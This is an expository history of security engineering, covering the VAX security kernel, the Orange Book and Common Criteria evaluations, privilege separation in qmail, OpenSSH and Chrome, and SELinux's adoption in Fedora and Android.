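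The VAX kernel still contained 48,785 executable statements, nearly a quarter of them in assembly language. That is comparable to the ring 0 of about 44,000 lines that Project Guardian had set out to shrink, though statements and lines are only roughly equivalent. The whole kernel ran with the highest privilege, and no hardware barrier separated its layers. It was this large partly for the sake of speed. KVM had used a smaller kernel with separate control programs above it, so many operations had to cross two boundaries. The VAX team let virtual machines call the kernel directly and accepted the extra code. Schaefer saw this conflict between speed and separation in many early projects. Dividing a system according to least privilege and least common mechanism meant switching contexts at each boundary, which slowed the system down.

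Karger and colleagues took usability seriously because high-security systems had a reputation for being hard to use. An administrator could type a command in VMS, which was untrusted but had familiar editing features. For a sensitive command, the kernel required the administrator to press the BREAK key, which no untrusted program could intercept. The kernel then displayed the command it had received and asked for confirmation. A hidden program could still change the command on its way to the kernel, but the administrator would see the altered version before approving it.

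After limited tuning, the VAX kernel ran at 30 to 90 percent of the speed of VMS on the bare machine, depending on the work. KVM, before any tuning, had run at 10 to 50 percent of the speed of VM/370, which was itself a virtual machine system with some loss of speed. On a typical day, about 40 of the VAX project's engineers and managers did their own work on the kernel. These figures come from the developers, but the daily use suggests that the system was practical for real work.

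### Why Digital cancelled it

VMS first started inside a virtual machine in July 1984. Full field testing outside Digital began in late 1989, which the developers later described as highly successful. They believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990, before the evaluation was complete.

Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that stopping was a better business decision than selling the kernel at a loss. Export controls would have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. The kernel ran on VAX models that were old and expensive by then, and potential customers had criticized its lack of support for Ethernet, the standard local network. Many of them were also replacing shared machines with workstations. Digital had plans to address all these problems, but Lipner did not expect sales to repay the cost.

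Some of Lipner's colleagues thought the kernel had enough potential users. Karger and his co-authors, writing before the cancellation, did not promise that Digital would sell it, and they recognized that a customer could buy several separate computers instead. Nobody on either side claimed that the kernel had failed technically. Lipner made the decision, so his account is the best evidence of Digital's motive, but it is also his justification. Some of the obstacles arose because the project took so long, which was partly due to the A1 requirements.

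Other vendors' experience supports him. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, so the company dropped the formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to Walker's consulting company.

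MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Secure systems took years to build and evaluate, so they were expensive and out of date when they went on sale. Agencies bought newer, cheaper systems instead, and low sales raised the price of the next secure system. One interviewee recalled government requests for proposals with strong security requirements that officials later waived or weakened, which gave vendors good reason to distrust the promised demand.

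A government contract could still produce an A1 system. The System Development Corporation received the rating in 1991 for Blacker, a set of devices that protected the Defense Data Network, after five years of detailed evaluation. Blacker had a definite customer and purpose, but the government had less influence over general products. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a subsequent NSA project, recalls that when the agency later tried to improve commercial products, the government market was "far too small" to influence successful vendors.

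### Labels that got in the way

Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls either. Banks worried more about someone altering a transaction than about someone reading it, and they had no equivalent of military clearances. By 1990, Lipner writes, it was clear that commercial customers did not require these controls and would not use them.

Military users had problems too. Schaefer had seen some of them at the Pentagon during the Vietnam War, on a system called ADEPT-50. When a user created a file, ADEPT-50 gave it the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session. It granted access only to people who were allowed to use every one of those files, which after a while often meant only one person. Users were also frustrated that they could not reopen files they had just closed.

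The Orange Book's labelled classes drew on a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, which Honeywell had already built into the Multics labels. Under the model, a program cannot write to a less secret level, so one running at Secret cannot send an unclassified reply. Lipner reports that in the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a system of this kind proved almost unusable for email among people with different clearances, and difficult to use securely. He gives no error rates, but the finding is consistent with the model's rules, because email constantly moves information between levels.

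Designers got around such obstacles with "trusted processes", programs exempt from some of the rules. The exemptions made systems usable but weakened the mathematical argument for the model, which assumed that every program obeyed the rules. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory also questioned the mathematics. He described a hypothetical "System Z" that answered any request by reducing every label to the lowest level, and claimed that the model's basic theorem still held for it. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model, but the difficulty of sending a message mattered more to ordinary users.

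### C2 by '92

In 1987 a federal committee on information security required agencies to use C2 systems wherever they processed national security information. The National Computer Security Center, which had originally regarded C2 as a first step, promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner thinks the scarcity of highly rated products may have prompted the change, and that the center's leaders had probably also accepted the limits of mandatory controls.

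No more than four evaluations were completed in any year from 1984 to 1991. The number rose to six in 1992, dipped to five in 1993 and jumped to 17 in 1994, then fell to 11 in 1995 and three in 1998. These totals cover every class and include network products, databases and repeat evaluations, so they overstate the number of different systems.

Lipner says agencies complied with the policy by default. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, and an agency would have had trouble finding a commercial one without a C2 evaluation. Agencies could therefore comply without giving up the software they wanted. Under the A1 program, customers had to accept slower or older machines to get assurance. C2 mostly required vendors to provide features such as access controls and audit logs, with evidence that fell far short of a verified design.

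A rating could also apply only to a configuration that few people would want. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in the summer of 1996 the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT held only for a stand-alone computer with its floppy drives disabled. The Defense Department was using Windows NT more and more. An agency that connected a rated product to a network was no longer using the configuration that the evaluators had examined.

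### The Common Criteria and the quarrel over what failed

The American evaluations were open only to US vendors, so other countries set up their own. Many adopted the European criteria known as ITSEC, so a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. Foreign critics, especially in Britain, objected that the Orange Book tied assurance to features. A simple device with excellent evidence of its security could not earn a high rating if it lacked the features that rating required.

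Negotiators replaced both schemes with the Common Criteria, which they signed in 1999. It largely followed the European practice of specifying features and assurance separately. One of the people behind the Orange Book thought this was a mistake. He argued that a program manager could understand "B2" as shorthand without knowing the details, but that buyers who could pick and choose would "get hurt real bad".

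The new scheme kept the long documents and the arguments over interpretation. Lipner writes that from the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers showed that evaluated commercial products fared no better under attack than others. Members of the scheme eventually moved towards narrow lists of features with tests for each. In 2014 the American branch concluded that broad evaluation of an operating system, the Orange Book's main focus, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

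Lipner finds it hard to see the Orange Book as anything but a failure if its aim was a good supply of high-assurance systems with mandatory controls. He sees a stronger case for success if the aim was to get security features into ordinary products, because most major vendors sought C2 ratings and the features C2 required became common. He leaves open whether vendors would have added those features anyway. Overall, he thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because researchers spent years on models and controls that customers never used.

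Schell drew a different lesson, arguing with Karger in their 2002 retrospective on the Multics evaluation that security kernels had proved effective against professional attackers who plant malicious software, and that the major vendors had largely ignored them. Lipner's evidence about evaluated products does not refute this, because hardly any high-assurance systems were on sale and the vulnerability finders were mostly breaking into products that had never been built around a verified kernel. Schell's argument also leaves Lipner's commercial objection unanswered, since a kernel protects only the customers who agree to use it. Schaefer adds that engineers struggled to turn least privilege and least common mechanism into efficient systems well before any of those systems reached a buyer.

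In 2014 customers could still buy one descendant of the kernel projects. BAE Systems was selling an updated SCOMP under the name STOP-OS.

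## qmail, OpenSSH and Chrome: splitting programs by privilege

From the mid-1990s, developers split some widely used programs into separate processes with different rights, so that a mistake in one part would not give an attacker the powers of the rest. Unlike the kernel projects behind the Orange Book, this technique, called privilege separation, did not require customers to change their operating system.

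Unix distinguishes mainly between ordinary users, who control their own files and processes, and the superuser, or root, who controls everything. A server that needs one of root's powers, such as reading the password database, usually gets all of them. An attacker who exploits a mistake anywhere in that server can then take over the machine.

### qmail's separate programs

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, started writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. Sendmail had about 41,000 lines of code, and its design made a minor bug in any of them a major security risk. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), Bernstein counted 14 Sendmail holes announced in 1996 and 1997.

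qmail divides the work among small programs. One receives messages from the network, another manages the queue, a third sends mail to other sites, and a fourth, qmail-local, delivers it to users on the same machine. Several of them run under special accounts with few rights. In the original documentation, Bernstein promised that an intruder who took over five of these programs and the whole mail queue still couldn't take over the system.

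Bernstein also reused the access controls that Unix already had. A user can leave instructions for handling incoming mail, including programs to run. Sendmail had its own code for checking who had written the instructions and whether that person could read the file. That code had many bugs, and as a young Unix user Bernstein had noticed Sendmail occasionally running his program under somebody else's identity. qmail starts qmail-local with the recipient's identity and leaves the checks to the operating system. This requires an extra process for each delivery but removes a lot of security code. By Bernstein's measure, the 1998 version of qmail had 124,540 words of code, compared with 232,188 in that year's Sendmail.

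In March 1997 Daniel J. Bernstein, qmail's author, offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in the program. The offer excluded faults in the operating system and attacks that merely overload a server. Ten years later, more than a million mail servers ran qmail, nobody had collected the prize, and he raised it to $1,000.

### The monitor and the child in OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server is harder to split than a mail server because it needs root privileges throughout a session, both to prove its identity with a secret key each time the two sides renew their encryption and to create a terminal for the user. Niels Provos and Markus Friedl produced a split version in early 2002. Provos announced it on Slashdot, in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, as a little project that had distracted him from his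 dissertation proposal.

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how OpenSSH separates privileges. For each new connection, the server starts a monitor, which keeps root privileges, and the monitor starts a child process. The child confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files, switches to an otherwise unused account, and only then begins to read from the network. The child alone interprets what the unauthenticated client sends.

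The child must send the monitor a request for anything that needs privilege. At the start, the monitor accepts only two requests, once each: one for the numbers needed to begin the key exchange, and one for a signature that proves the server's identity. The monitor returns the signature but never the secret key. After the key exchange, the child can submit a user name to be checked, and then a password or another proof of identity. The monitor decides whether the login succeeds, so a hijacked child can't log somebody in on its own. If the child sends a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down.

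After a successful login, the child needs the user's rights. Unix doesn't let an unprivileged process change its identity, so the child hands its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child under the user's account, which picks up where the old one stopped. Transferring the state was messy. The compression library, for example, relies on everything it has already processed in the session, so Provos and Friedl had to write a special memory allocator to carry its data across. When the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes it to the child, already open. The open terminal is a capability of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described, since the child can use it without having the right to open it.

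Splitting OpenSSH by privilege changed about 950 of its 44,000 lines and added roughly 3,000. Afterwards, 75 percent of OpenSSH's own code ran without special privilege, or 68 percent of the server's code when the encryption and compression libraries are included. On a 1.13 GHz laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and copying a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences were within the measurement error. The monitor and the child exchange only short messages, so OpenSSH avoided the slowdown seen in Multics and the early security kernels.

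Provos and colleagues made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that, if mistakes are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker root. Their review of five actual flaws is better evidence. Three could have let a stranger become root without logging in, and two let a logged-in user do so. In the divided server, all five were in code that ran without root's rights. Some were unknown when Provos and Friedl wrote the new version, so they can't have designed it around those flaws. One was in the compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code would not have found it.

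An attacker who takes over the child process can still open network connections from the server, which is dangerous if other machines trust its address. The attacker can also send malformed requests to the monitor or attack the Unix kernel. Provos and colleagues assumed that the kernel was secure, so the trusted computing base still included a large supervisor of the kind Anderson had considered impossible to analyse. It also included the remaining third of the server's code, where a mistake could still give an attacker root access.

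OpenSSH soon turned privilege separation on by default, with a setting for administrators who wanted to disable it. OpenSSH later made it mandatory.

### Bernstein's case against least privilege

By 2007 Bernstein had decided that the separate accounts in qmail had been a waste of effort. He called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and listed it among the distractions that keep programmers from making software secure. He argued that taking rights away from a program may limit the damage from a security hole but almost never closes it.

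One of Bernstein's examples was a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it couldn't touch the user's disk. It later turned out to have a bug that let an attacker falsify every address Netscape received and take over the user's web connections, so the confinement hadn't made the bug any less urgent to fix. Bernstein said the same of qmail. An attacker who took over the part that sends mail to other sites wouldn't become root, but could still read and alter all the outgoing mail.

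Bernstein wanted programmers to reduce the amount of trusted code, meaning code whose bugs could violate the user's security requirements. His example was a program that decompresses a picture. If the program can only read the compressed file, write out the picture and use a fixed amount of memory, an attacker who takes control of it can produce any picture he likes, but he could already do that by sending a different file. Bugs in the program therefore no longer matter for security. Bernstein admitted that no part of qmail met this standard, and he thought qmail had stayed secure because it had very few bugs.

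Bernstein's disagreement with Saltzer and Schroeder is narrower than his language suggests. They recommended least privilege because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and he accepted that it may do that. His sandbox for the picture program applies the principle in an extreme form. He rejected taking away some of a program's rights and then treating it as safe. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2018), a commentary with the same title as his paper, accepts his overall argument but questions whether least privilege brings no progress at all.

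Bernstein's evidence was also thin. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, complained that Bernstein compared qmail only with Sendmail and ignored its newer rivals Postfix, Exim and Courier. Omitting Postfix matters because it also consists of cooperating processes. Sendmail and qmail differ in size, structure and author, so comparing the two can't show which difference kept qmail secure.

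OpenSSH does fairly well by Bernstein's test. Before login, each child process handles only one connection, so an attacker who takes over a child mostly gains control of his own session, which he already had.

### The 2005 flaws

In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski published three flaws in qmail. The program stored the lengths of its data in 32-bit numbers. If the data grew to nearly four gigabytes, a calculation could wrap round to a much smaller number, and qmail would then copy the data into a space too small to hold it. Bernstein denied that this was a security hole, arguing that nobody gave gigabytes of memory to the program that receives mail from the network. In 2007 he wrote that an overflow Guninski had pointed out was the closest qmail had come to having a security hole.

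Fifteen years later the security company Qualys came across the same flaws during an audit. According to Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), they also affected qmail-local, which also handles messages from outside. Every qmail package Qualys examined limited the receiving program's memory, but none limited qmail-local's. On a default installation of Debian's package, Qualys could send one enormous message and run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts.

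Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended that others do the same. Guninski asked whether Bernstein had paid Qualys the bounty. Qualys said he had not, because he blamed the operating systems' start-up scripts. *Debian Security Advisory DSA-4692-1* (Bonaccorso, 2020) announced Debian's repairs five days after Qualys published its findings.

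The attack supports part of Bernstein's argument. An attacker who can run commands as the people whose mail is on the server gets most of what a mail server has to protect, even without root. But the separation did limit the damage. Because qmail-local runs with the recipient's rights and handles root's mail under a special account, the attacker could not take over the whole machine. By contrast, a hole that another researcher found in 2003 in Sendmail's code for reading message headers gave an attacker root.

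The attack is harder to reconcile with Bernstein's belief that a low bug rate had kept qmail safe. The bug was in a small program, and Bernstein, an exceptionally careful programmer, had known about it for 15 years. The memory limit had protected the receiving program, and Bernstein included such a limit in his own sandbox. It didn't protect qmail-local because qmail's packagers had to set it and hadn't.

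Qualys also found a hole that reducing privilege did close. Debian's qmail package included a third-party add-on that checked whether an email address was valid by looking in users' home directories. Because the add-on ran as root, a local user could use it to find out whether any file existed, even in directories he had no permission to access. Qualys fixed this by making the add-on switch to the user's identity before looking.

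### Chrome's sandbox

Bernstein had also complained in 2007 that operating systems did nothing to stop one web page from stealing another's data inside the same browser. Most browsers then ran as a single process with all the user's rights, so a bug in the code for displaying images could let a website read the user's files or install malicious software.

Google built its new browser, Chrome, on Chromium, an open-source project that divides the browser in two. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes the design and compares it to the separation in OpenSSH. One part, the rendering engine, interprets a web page's text, scripts and pictures and produces an image of the finished page. Attackers had found most of the holes in earlier browsers in this complicated work. The rendering engine runs in a sandbox, a set of operating system restrictions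 that on Windows made it fail almost every access check. The other part, the browser kernel, draws the image on the screen, uses the network and stores passwords. When the kernel fetches the small icon that identifies a website, it has a rendering engine decode even that file.

File uploads show how the division works. If a rendering engine could upload any file, an attacker who controlled it could steal the user's documents. Chrome's browser kernel therefore displays the file selection dialog itself and lets a rendering engine upload only the files the user picked for it. Because the kernel treats the user's choice as permission, Chrome doesn't need a separate prompt. The design follows least privilege, and it also follows psychological acceptability because users choose files as they did before.

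To find out how much the sandbox would help, Barth and colleagues collected 129 security flaws that Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple had repaired in their browsers in the year to July 2008. They worked out where each would have been in Chrome and assigned 87 to the rendering engine. Of the 54 flaws that let attackers run their own code, they placed 38, or 70 percent, in the rendering engine and 11 in the browser kernel. They couldn't classify the remaining five, all from Internet Explorer. In eight of the 11 kernel cases, the browser had failed to check what it passed to the operating system, and more sandboxing would not have helped.

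The 70 percent figure is a projection, because the researchers, who had worked on Chrome, were testing it against other companies' bugs. It also assumes the sandbox holds. The counts are rough, since a single entry for Firefox often covered 20 or 30 separate bugs. The comparison supports their decision to put the riskiest code in the sandbox, but not any claim that the rest was small enough to inspect, since the browser kernel had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with roughly a million in the rendering engine.

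Compatibility limited the design in two major ways. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, because they were written to use the webcam and write to the disk. And a single rendering engine could hold pages from several websites, with only its own checks to keep them apart. An attacker who took control of it could read the login cookies for every site and the passwords stored in the browser. Researchers had already built browsers that separated sites more strictly, but those browsers broke many existing pages or needed website owners to cooperate.

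Chrome therefore protected the computer from the web but did not protect websites from one another. In *The "Web/Local" Boundary Is Fuzzy*, Jia, Chua and colleagues (2016) questioned whether this boundary was still useful when billions of people used cloud services such as Dropbox and Google Drive. An attacker who can read a person's online storage may not need the files on their disk.

### Site Isolation

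In July 2018 Google switched on Site Isolation for Chrome on desktop and laptop computers, giving each website its own rendering processes. The project began as a defence against bugs in the rendering engine, but the discovery of the Spectre attacks, which can read data from the same process without exploiting a browser bug, made it more urgent.

The hardest part was handling pages that contain other pages. A news site may include an advertisement from one company and a video from another, and Chrome had to run each in a separate process while making them look and behave like a single page. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that this took five years and involved about 350 contributors, who added or changed around 450,000 lines of code. They even had to rebuild the feature that searches for a word on a page, because the browser now had to collect results from several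 processes without revealing to one site what the search had found in another.

Chrome still separates sites less strictly than the web's rules do. Those rules treat `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` as different, but Chrome lets them share a process because some pages depend on joining the two. Chrome also tries to keep sensitive files from one site out of another site's process, but many websites mislabel their files, and blocking by label alone would have stopped 20 percent of responses. Chrome therefore checks the contents first and lets a file through unless they strongly indicate a protected type. This reduces blocking to under 1 percent but reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults.

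Reis and colleagues measured the costs by comparing large groups of Windows users with and without Site Isolation in October 2018.

| Measure | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 | about 43% more |
| Total memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | about 13% more |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | about 9% more |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | about 2% longer |
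| The same, after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | about 28% longer |

Memory use grew much less than the number of processes because each process did less and tabs from the same site could often share a process. Unusual pages could use far more memory, however. In a laboratory test, one gaming site that needed ten processes used 89 percent more.

In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's data. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation protected desktop users against both. The numbers are small, and researchers may have lost interest in a kind of bug that had become less useful. Fourteen other reported bugs let attackers steal images or media from other sites, because Site Isolation doesn't separate those kinds of files.

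Site Isolation came to phones later because they have less memory. The Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (October 2019) announced it for Android, but only for sites where people enter passwords.

### The Rule of 2

Sandboxing helps only if programmers keep risky code inside the sandbox. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* gives them a test for new code. It may combine at most two of the following:

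- input from an untrustworthy source;
- a programming language that doesn't prevent memory errors;
- high privilege.

Under Chromium's *rule of 2*, code should not combine data from the internet, an unsafe language such as C++, and high privilege. A programmer who has to interpret such data in C++ must therefore put the code in a sandbox. If the code needs high privilege, the programmer must use a safer language. According to an earlier copy of the guideline, the security team will generally not approve code that combines all three. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and notes its similarity to his own warning about AI agents.

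The original Chrome would have failed the test because its browser kernel, written in C++ and running at full privilege, read the headers of web responses and decompressed their contents. The designers put this work in the kernel to save time and avoid complicating the network code.

The rule also allows for the limits of sandboxing. Google's engineers studied 912 serious bugs in Chrome releases since 2015 and found that about 70 percent were memory errors (TechSpot, *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues*). Google said it was reaching the limits of what it could do with sandboxes and Site Isolation.

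### Why these changes spread

Users of OpenSSH and Chrome had nothing to configure. OpenSSH users typed the same commands as before, and Chrome users visited the same websites. The Orange Book's labelled systems, by contrast, had made it difficult to answer an email.

The developers also controlled both sides of every boundary they created. Provos and Friedl could change the monitor and the child together. Google could rebuild whatever Site Isolation broke, try each stage on a small share of users, and withdraw it if something went wrong. Developers of general-purpose tools didn't have this advantage. Kilpatrick's *Privman* (2003) reported that the existing tools for writing secure Unix programs were not winning acceptance, and proposed a library to help other programmers divide their software, but each programmer would still have had to decide to use it.

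Control also let the developers decide how much overhead to accept. OpenSSH's separation added almost none. Google decided that Site Isolation was worth using 9 to 13 percent more memory on its users' devices.

The protection was weakest where it depended on people outside the project. Bernstein's memory limit depended on the people who packaged qmail, and Flash could not fit inside Chrome's sandbox unless its makers rewrote it. Browser extensions, small add-on programs mostly written by outsiders, caused similar trouble for Site Isolation. They could insert scripts into a web page to request data from other sites, and Chrome could not tell those requests from an attacker's. In 2019 Google was moving the requests into separate processes and helping the extensions' developers rewrite their code.

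## SELinux and mandatory access control in Linux and Android

OpenSSH and Chrome give up rights because their developers rewrote them to do so. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) restricts programs from outside, so it also works on programs whose developers never considered limiting their rights. The NSA developed it for Linux, the free operating system kernel used on many servers and on every Android phone. SELinux is a form of mandatory access control, which commercial customers had rejected in the 1980s.

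The NSA's developers thought older, clearance-based mandatory control was partly to blame for that. Loscocco and Smalley (2001) explain in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* that clearance-based control does little to protect data from tampering or to limit a program to the rights its job requires. The NSA and a contractor, Secure Computing Corporation, therefore separated the rules from the code that enforces them, so that each site could choose its own rules. Unlike the builders of the A1 systems, they did not make high assurance a goal.

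### How SELinux decides

SELinux gives every process and every file a label. The most important part of the label is its type. A web server's process might have the type `httpd_t`, and the pages it serves the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. A policy consists mainly of rules such as this one, which lets the server read its pages:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { open read };`

This scheme is called type enforcement. SELinux denies any access that no rule allows, even to a process that runs as root.

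A process normally keeps its type when it starts another program, but the policy can specify a change, for example when the system starts the web server. A separate permission determines which programs can start a process of a given type. Without it, an attacker could enter any type by running the system's loader, which nearly every process must be allowed to run.

Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in a web server running as root and makes it open `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux keeps users' scrambled passwords. Without SELinux, the kernel checks whether the process may read the file. Root can read everything, so the attacker gets the file and can use another machine to guess the passwords.

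With SELinux, the kernel makes the same check first, and the request passes. The kernel then calls SELinux just before opening the file, and SELinux looks up the pair of types, `httpd_t` and `shadow_t`. It checks a cache of earlier decisions and goes to the full policy only if the answer isn't there. No rule lets the web server read the password file, so the kernel returns an error and logs the refusal. However, the attacker still controls the web server and can read anything the policy lets the server read, including any customer database the website needs.

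Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the results of earlier checks. SELinux caches such results, but it clears the cache when the policy changes and repeats the check each time a process reads or writes an open file, so an administrator can withdraw a right that is already in use. Loscocco and Smalley acknowledged that in the 2001 version, a process that had mapped a file into its memory could keep using it after the policy changed.

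### The Linux Security Modules compromise

NSA developers presented SELinux at a meeting of Linux kernel developers in 2001 and argued that the standard kernel needed mandatory access control. Several other projects had competing designs. Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into Linux, preferred a general framework that would spare him from choosing among them. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) reports that he wanted the framework to be simple and efficient, to work with any security model, and to change the kernel as little as possible.

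The resulting framework, Linux Security Modules (LSM), places hooks in the kernel's code immediately before the kernel uses a file, process or other object. Each hook calls whichever security module the administrator has loaded. Earlier add-ons intercepted requests as they entered the kernel, which gave a program time to change something between the check and the use. Karger and Schell had exploited such a delay in Multics. LSM avoids the problem because its hooks run after the kernel has found the object.

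To keep the changes small, Wright and colleagues limited most hooks to refusing access. If the kernel's ordinary check fails, the kernel doesn't call the module. They also considered moving all access decisions into modules, which would have put the protection code in one place. But those decisions were so mixed up with other error checking that the team expected the move to create new security bugs.

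The framework added at most 0.3 percent to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. SELinux itself had a larger effect: with it loaded, a web server accepted about 16 percent fewer connections per second on one processor and 21 percent fewer on two. These figures come from an experimental kernel in 2002, and the developers already knew the network hooks needed work. Administrators who didn't want SELinux could leave it out and avoid most of the slowdown.

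### Fedora's strict policy

Fedora, a Linux distribution backed by Red Hat, first tried SELinux in 2004, in test versions of Fedora Core 2, using a strict policy from the NSA that covered the whole system. *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, a mailing-list account by someone involved, says the team found hundreds of problems in the policy. SELinux also caused conflicts on systems that users had customized in unexpected ways. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, reported after talking to colleagues at Red Hat that a high percentage of Fedora's own developers had apparently turned it off. Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* says that in the finished release of Fedora Core 2, users got SELinux only if they asked for it during installation.

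The rules for a single program suggest why a policy for the whole system was so hard to get right. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) describes the rules for ntpd, which keeps the computer's clock accurate. Among other things, ntpd needed permission to change its own priority and to use its network port, a file recording the clock's drift, and the system's source of random numbers. If a policy omits one of these permissions, the program may fail.

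Such failures prompt the complaints that Saltzer and Schroeder expected, but repairing a policy is harder than adding a user's name to an access list. Fedora's guide, which Edge quotes, said that running the strict policy on a nonstandard installation would require local expertise. A user without that expertise could get a broken program working again by turning SELinux off.

Fedora Core 3 therefore turned SELinux on by default with a much narrower "targeted" policy. In the test version Edge examined, it restricted nine network services, including the web server, and put most other processes in a type called `unconfined_t`, where ordinary Linux permissions applied. A hijacked web server still couldn't read the password file. But a program a user downloaded could do whatever the user could, and such borrowed software was the main reason Saltzer and Schroeder had wanted mandatory control.

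The strict policy soon lost support. In October 2005 a volunteer published fixes for the Fedora Core 3 version and warned that users had to be prepared to modify it. He asked whether Red Hat would provide updated packages, and Walsh (2005) answered "No" in *FC3 strict policy*. The targeted policy could also break programs. In June 2005 an update stopped Sendmail from using a standard library, even though Sendmail was running in the supposedly unconfined type. Smalley confirmed the fault in *selinux-policy-targeted update is dangerous*, a Fedora mailing list discussion.

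### How many people switched it off

Installation guides for other software often told readers to disable SELinux if something didn't work. The best figures on how many people did so come from Smolt, a program that collected hardware details and settings from Fedora users who agreed to share them. In February 2008 it showed SELinux enabled on only 46.7 percent of 347,347 machines. Morris (2008) pointed out in *SELinux smolt stats* that Smolt had collected this setting only since Fedora 8, but the total included machines with older releases. The figure Morris obtained for Fedora 8 alone was 94 percent.

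Chuck Anderson (2008) posted figures in *SElinux on upgraded machines* showing that, by December, SELinux was enabled on 85.5 percent of machines and blocking forbidden access on 75.7 percent. Another 16 percent had disabled it, not installed it, or set it only to log violations, and the remaining 8 percent gave the name of a policy instead of a mode. Most of the machines were desktops and laptops, so the figures reveal little about servers. They suggest that most Fedora users who took part had ignored the advice to switch SELinux off, which the targeted policy had also given them less reason to follow.

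### Android's smaller policy

Android gives each app its own Linux user ID, so ordinary permissions keep most apps out of one another's files. When Stephen Smalley and Robert Craig of the NSA began adapting SELinux to Android, a bug in any system service that ran as root could still give an attacker control of the whole phone, and an app could still mistakenly leave its private files open to every other app.

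Smalley and Craig wrote a new policy for Android from scratch because they considered the standard Linux policy too large and too closely tied to ordinary Linux software (*Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, 2013).

| | Android policy | Fedora policy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of compiled policy | 71K | 4,828K |
| Types for processes | 39 | 702 |
| Allow rules | 1,251 | 96,010 |
| Unconfined process types | 3 | 61 |

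Android's policy could be small because its system services were known in advance and apps could share a few sets of rules, with an extra label to keep each app's files separate. App developers didn't have to write any policy, and Smalley and Craig limited SELinux's scope to keep it that way. They had started to extend SELinux to the services through which apps share data, but this would have required changes to an interface that existing apps used, so they removed the code and developed separate controls for that layer.

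They then tested the system against seven published exploits that gave an attacker root access. One of them, GingerBreak, attacked vold, a service that manages memory cards and runs as root. Vold did not check that the messages it received came from the kernel, so GingerBreak could send it a malformed one and make it run the attacker's program.

SELinux first stopped GingerBreak from reading the information it needed to aim the attack. Smalley and Craig granted that permission to see what would happen, and SELinux blocked the connection to vold. When they allowed the connection, SELinux kept vold from running the attacker's program. When they allowed that too, SELinux prevented the program from creating a permanent root shell, a command line with root's identity. After they removed every obstacle to creating the shell, the attacker got it, but SELinux still withheld root's powers.

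None of the other six exploits gained root's powers either, although some could still run under root's identity. The policy would also have protected private files that Skype, the Opera browser and a security app had left open to other apps. Smalley and Craig were testing their own work, but they had written the initial policy before reading about any of these attacks, except for the rules for a debugging tool, which they added during the tests. Before they added those rules, the exploit against that tool ran as root, though without root's powers.

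Smalley and Craig acknowledged that SELinux cannot stop attacks that use only rights the policy grants, or most attacks on the kernel, which enforces the policy. SELinux had little effect on speed. Over 200 runs of a general benchmark, the average score fell from 4,173 to 4,165, well within normal variation, although the database score fell by about 4 percent.

Google introduced SELinux to Android in stages. According to a timeline by Smalley (2014), Google invited the NSA team to submit its code in January 2012, three days after the team released it. Android 4.3, in July 2013, only logged what the policy would have blocked. Android 4.4 began enforcing the policy for a few crucial services that October, and Android 5.0 extended enforcement to the whole system, as the Android Open Source Project explains. Developers could leave a new service in logging mode while the rest of the phone enforced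 the policy. Fedora had instead started by enforcing a policy for everything, then scaled it back when programs broke.

### The size of the rules

Karger and Schell used SELinux as a warning about complexity in their 2002 retrospective. The 1973 Multics supervisor, considered very large at the time, took up about 628K bytes of code and fixed data. They cited an estimate of 1,767K for SELinux with its example policy, about 2.8 times as much, without counting the rest of the Linux kernel. They called the numbers "quite inexact", and their wording leaves it unclear whether the larger figure covers SELinux's code as well as its policy. The sizes are also hard to compare because the Multics supervisor ran the whole machine, whereas a policy is mostly a table of permissions, which is easier to check than the same amount of code.

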